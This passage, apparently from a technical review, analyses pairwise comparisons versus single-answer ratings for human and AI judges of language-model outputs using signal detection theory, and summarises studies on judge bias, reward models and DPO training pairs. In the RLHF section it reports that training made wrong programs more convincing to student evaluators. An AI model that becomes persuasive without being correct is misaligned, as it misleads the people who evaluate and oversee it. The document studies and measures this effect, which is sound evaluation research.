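The human figure of 53% comes from majority verdicts of three workers, with a tie recorded when all three voted differently. If workers voted independently and chose each response equally often, each would have had to name a winner about two-thirds of the time to produce that figure. The gap between one worker and the AI judge may therefore be smaller than the gap between 53% and 87%.

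On comparisons, the AI judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.49 against 0.54), but on single answers it agreed with them much less well (0.31 against 0.49). On single answers it also missed hallucinations and gave higher scores than people did. Watts and colleagues call the AI judge over-optimistic, which could mean a low criterion, poor discrimination or both. Researchers who collected only comparisons would have concluded that it was a reasonable substitute for people and missed its generosity.

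Most workers found comparisons easier. Judging single answers took longer, partly because workers had to search online to check for hallucinations. This checking may be part of the benefit of single-answer judgments, since it gives raters evidence they would not get from a quick comparison.

### How far ratings and rankings disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, independently, comparisons of the same responses that allowed "equal" as an answer. They converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which response in each pair had the higher score. The converted ratings differed from the direct comparisons for about 60% of pairs, which they call an inconsistency problem.

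| Result for a pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result from both methods | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one method, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement comes from pairs that are equal under only one method, which we should expect when a seven-point scale gives similar responses the same score. When people rated two responses equally, they still picked a winner in the comparison 67% of the time. The AI figures are harder to interpret because Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if its choice changed, so some of its "equal" results come from position bias.

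Opposite winners are a more serious conflict. When people's ratings and comparisons both gave a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time. But people also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table's human column agree 63.1% of the time (40.6 + 45.0/2). If different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, as the researchers' examples suggest, ordinary disagreement between annotators could explain nearly all of the inconsistency.

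The choice of method may still affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges evaluated the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When the judges made comparisons, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When they gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. With 553 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the reversal under ratings is well within chance. The advantage under comparisons is larger but not conclusive.

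### What approvals revealed about RLHF

Wen and colleagues showed students one program at a time and found an 18.3-point rise in approvals of wrong programs. A comparison-only evaluation could have missed this rise completely. Suppose that before the model's training, students approved 70% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones, and that training made every program look 0.48 standard deviations more convincing.

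| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a right program | 70% | 84% |
| Approves a wrong program | 30% | 48% |
| Chooses the right program from a mixed pair | 77% | 77% |

Choice accuracy doesn't change because d′ is 1.05 in both columns. If a developer also compared the two models directly, students would prefer a wrong program from the new model to a wrong program from the old one 63% of the time. Without checking the programs, the developer would probably count that as an improvement.

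If RLHF had instead made only the wrong programs more convincing, d′ would have fallen, and the drop would have been visible in mixed pairs from the new model. We can't tell from the published rise in approvals of wrong programs how much of the change was of each kind, but we could by calculating d′ from the students' approvals of right and wrong programs before and after training.

### Comparisons and scores from AI judges

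Researchers have run larger tests of the two methods on AI judges, which are easy to question twice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses one at a time from 0 to 100, then compare 7,000 pairs of them. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 59.8% of the pairs had tied scores. When it compared the responses directly, it judged 3.9% of the pairs to be ties.

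GPT-5's comparisons picked up real differences that its scores missed. In 3,662 pairs, its scores were tied although the reference labels favoured one response. When it compared the two responses directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Landesberg also measured the benefit of the judge's choices on a scale from 0% for picking at random to 100% for always picking the better response. Comparisons raised this from 21.1% to 61.2%. The sample includes 500 easy pairs with one deliberately unhelpful response, which inflates both figures, and he warns that the gains did not always carry over to choosing among four responses.

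His data also show why single-answer scores can look more accurate than they are. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference labels. The two correlated at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. A judge can therefore seem accurate by recognising which prompts get good answers. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes that shared component, as expected from the earlier argument about correlated evidence.

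The same fine resolution makes AI judges more sensitive to irrelevant differences. Tripathi and colleagues had another model rewrite the response a judge had liked less, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. Judges then switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when comparing, but in only 9% when scoring. On pairs matched in quality, the judges gave tied scores 85% to 93% of the time but rarely declared a tie when comparing.

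Coarse scores would explain part of this result, because a small effect of style can decide a close comparison but seldom changes a score. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one response broke formatting instructions and had an assertive tone. The tone barely changed how often scores ranked the response that followed the instructions higher, but it made comparisons much less accurate, especially when the other response broke only one or two instructions. This suggests that scoring one response at a time kept the judges focused on the instructions, at least for the two models in this test, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

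An irrelevant cue can also sway human listeners when they compare recordings. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested AI models that judge speech recordings and checked some of the results with 15 listeners. When the only difference between two clips was that one was six decibels louder, the five AI judges that compared clips preferred the louder one 58% of the time on average, and the listeners 61%. Loudness had no consistent effect on the scores that AI judges gave to single clips. One judge gave identical scores to clips that it distinguished when comparing them.

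Huo and colleagues see this partly as an advantage of comparisons, which make a judge's shortcuts easier to find. A developer can use comparisons to detect a bias and scores to limit its effect on an evaluation. But a low rate of style bias in scores could just mean that the scores are too coarse to show it.

### Moving the criterion without moving d′

If signal detection theory describes a judge well, some changes to the task should shift the judge's criterion without changing d′. Only single-answer judgments can test this prediction.

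Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had language models decide whether single German texts came from a person or an AI. A pilot with four commercial models shows how much a strict criterion can hide a judge's discrimination. None of the models called more than 16% of the AI-written chat messages "AI" under any prompt, which puts the criterion for saying "AI" about one standard deviation or more above the mean for AI messages. But the confidence ratings of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. By Green's theorem, a judge that chose according to those ratings would pick out the AI message in 69% to 90% of random pairs of one AI and one human message, even though Claude missed most AI messages when judging them one at a time.

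In the main study, Laubrock told six open-weight models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal observer would respond by moving its criterion, with no change in d′. Raising the stated proportion from 20% to 80% should raise its log odds for "AI" by 2.77. The models shifted by less than this before post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant), and most shifted by more afterwards. Post-training also made the models discriminate less well, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average.

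A different attempt to move only the criterion failed. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small language models answer trivia questions and used the probability each assigned to its own answer as evidence that the answer was correct. He varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The criterion moved as he had predicted, but the area under the ROC curve also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15. Changing the temperature changes the models' answers as well as their confidence in them, so it is not like telling a rater to be stricter.

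The fitted values for one of his models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, aren't reliable enough to show that sensitivity stayed constant. They fit the prediction, since sensitivity, measured by a version of d′ that allows unequal spread, stayed between 1.37 and 1.50 while the criterion rose by 0.78. But the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.738 at the lowest temperature to 0.809 at the highest, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from 0.90 to 1.24. The fitted values and the area should agree if the evidence is normally distributed.

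Cacioli also tried to match the sensitivity from confidence with the d′ from a task in which the models chose among four answers. The four-way task gave the higher value, by 1.9 on average. Two models got 97.5% and 94.5% of the four-way questions right, and when accuracy is near 100%, a small change in it makes a large difference to d′. The scoring method also missed many correct answers in the confidence task (about 30% in a spot-check), which lowered the estimates there.

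The two tasks used different wrong answers too. In the confidence task, they were the model's own mistakes, which were likely enough under the model for it to generate them. In the four-way task, they were distractors that Cacioli had selected to resemble the right answer in subject and length. The mismatch is therefore little evidence for or against the difference model, but it suggests that developers should measure comparisons and single-answer judgments on the same responses, preferably with wrong answers sampled from the model they are training.

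### Whether the quality of training pairs matters

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so in theory a reward model learns as much from a pair of excellent responses as from a pair of poor ones with the same difference. Studies of trained models have produced conflicting results on whether developers should select pairs by overall quality. Most of these studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

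He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, recommend pairs in which an AI judge scored the responses at least 8 out of 9 and the gap between them is 2 or 3. If both responses had to reach 8, the gap could be at most 1, so the threshold presumably applies to only one of them. In that case, the experiment didn't test pairs where both are excellent. Choosing pairs by these rules and mixing in responses from other models together raised the average benchmark score by 2.46 points, but this total doesn't show how much of the gain came from overall quality.

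Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, looked only at the gap. They trained models by DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and performance fell as the gap shrank. Performance improved when they instead used the small-gap pairs to train the model to imitate the chosen response, ignoring the rejected one.

The missing information about quality matters more when a model is trained to imitate the chosen response. DPO only requires that response to be better than the other one, but imitation treats it as a good example, so if both responses are wrong, the model learns from a wrong answer. Pang and colleagues did not select by the chosen response's own score, so their result may depend on their dataset being generally good.

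The two studies also disagree about which score gaps work best. He and colleagues favour medium gaps, and they got their best results from prompts on which different models' responses had similar scores. Pang and colleagues got their best DPO results from large gaps. Both studies used scores from AI models, so some of the disagreement could come from the judges.

Evidence on how to collect the labels is mixed as well. He and colleagues trained better models on pairs built from single-answer scores than on pairs that the AI judge had scored side by side (an average benchmark score of 43.5 against 41.5). Wang and colleagues found the opposite with human labels. In their early experiments, reward models trained on comparisons derived from ratings were weaker than those trained on comparisons people made directly.

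Wang and colleagues got their best result by combining the two kinds of human label. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%, and one trained on ratings and then comparisons scored 93.7%. These differences are small, and RewardBench tests only whether a model ranks two responses to the same prompt correctly. It doesn't test whether scores are comparable across prompts, which should be the main benefit of training on ratings.

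### A design that measures all three quantities

After someone has checked which responses are correct, a developer can measure d′, position bias and the criterion by having the same raters judge the same responses both in pairs and one at a time.

1. The rater sees one response at a time and approves or rejects it. Responses to the same prompt appear well apart.
2. Later, the rater sees both responses to a prompt in random order and chooses the correct one.

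The developer should include some pairs where both responses are right or both are wrong, so that raters can't assume exactly one is correct. Asking for the two verdicts while the pair is on the screen would be quicker, but seeing a right answer can help raters spot the wrong one beside it, which would make the approval rate for wrong answers too low.

Suppose two raters each judge 400 mixed pairs, with the correct response in the first slot for half of them. The counts are invented.

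| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the first slot when it holds the correct response | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Chooses the first slot when it holds the incorrect response | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Approved only the correct response | 158 | 158 |
| Approved only the incorrect response | 38 | 38 |
| Approved both | 162 | 42 |
| Approved neither | 42 | 162 |

The choices are the same for both raters, with H at 0.80 and F at 0.35. Then z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.39, which gives

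d′ = (0.84 + 0.39)/√2 = 0.87

b = (0.84 − 0.39)/2 = 0.23

Both raters slightly favour the first slot. For the verdicts, H is the approval rate for correct responses and F is the approval rate for incorrect ones. Rater A approved 320 of the 400 correct responses (158 + 162) and 200 of the 400 incorrect ones (38 + 162). Rater B approved 200 correct responses and 80 incorrect ones.

| | H | F | d′ = z(H) − z(F) | C = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 |
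|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Rater B | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Rater A approves two and a half times as many wrong answers as Rater B, although their comparison labels are identical. These labels also don't show that Rater B had already rejected the winning response in 162 of 400 pairs.

The developer can also use the two d′ estimates to check the difference model. The estimates are 0.87 and 0.84, each with a standard error of about 0.10, so they agree. If the evidence for two responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the choices would have given a d′ of about 1.19, and 400 pairs would probably be enough to detect that gap. A lower d′ from the choices than from the verdicts could mean that raters were guessing on close pairs or reading only one response. Unequal spread can produce a gap in either direction, and a developer who suspects it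 can replace the approve-or-reject verdict with a confidence scale and plot the ROC curve.

Measuring the criterion takes fewer labels than measuring d′. With 400 pairs, the criterion's standard error is about 0.05, and the two raters' criteria differ by 0.84. With only 25 mixed pairs (50 verdicts) per rater, that difference would still be about three standard errors. A developer who already collects comparisons could therefore measure each rater's leniency by adding single-answer judgments on a few dozen checked pairs.
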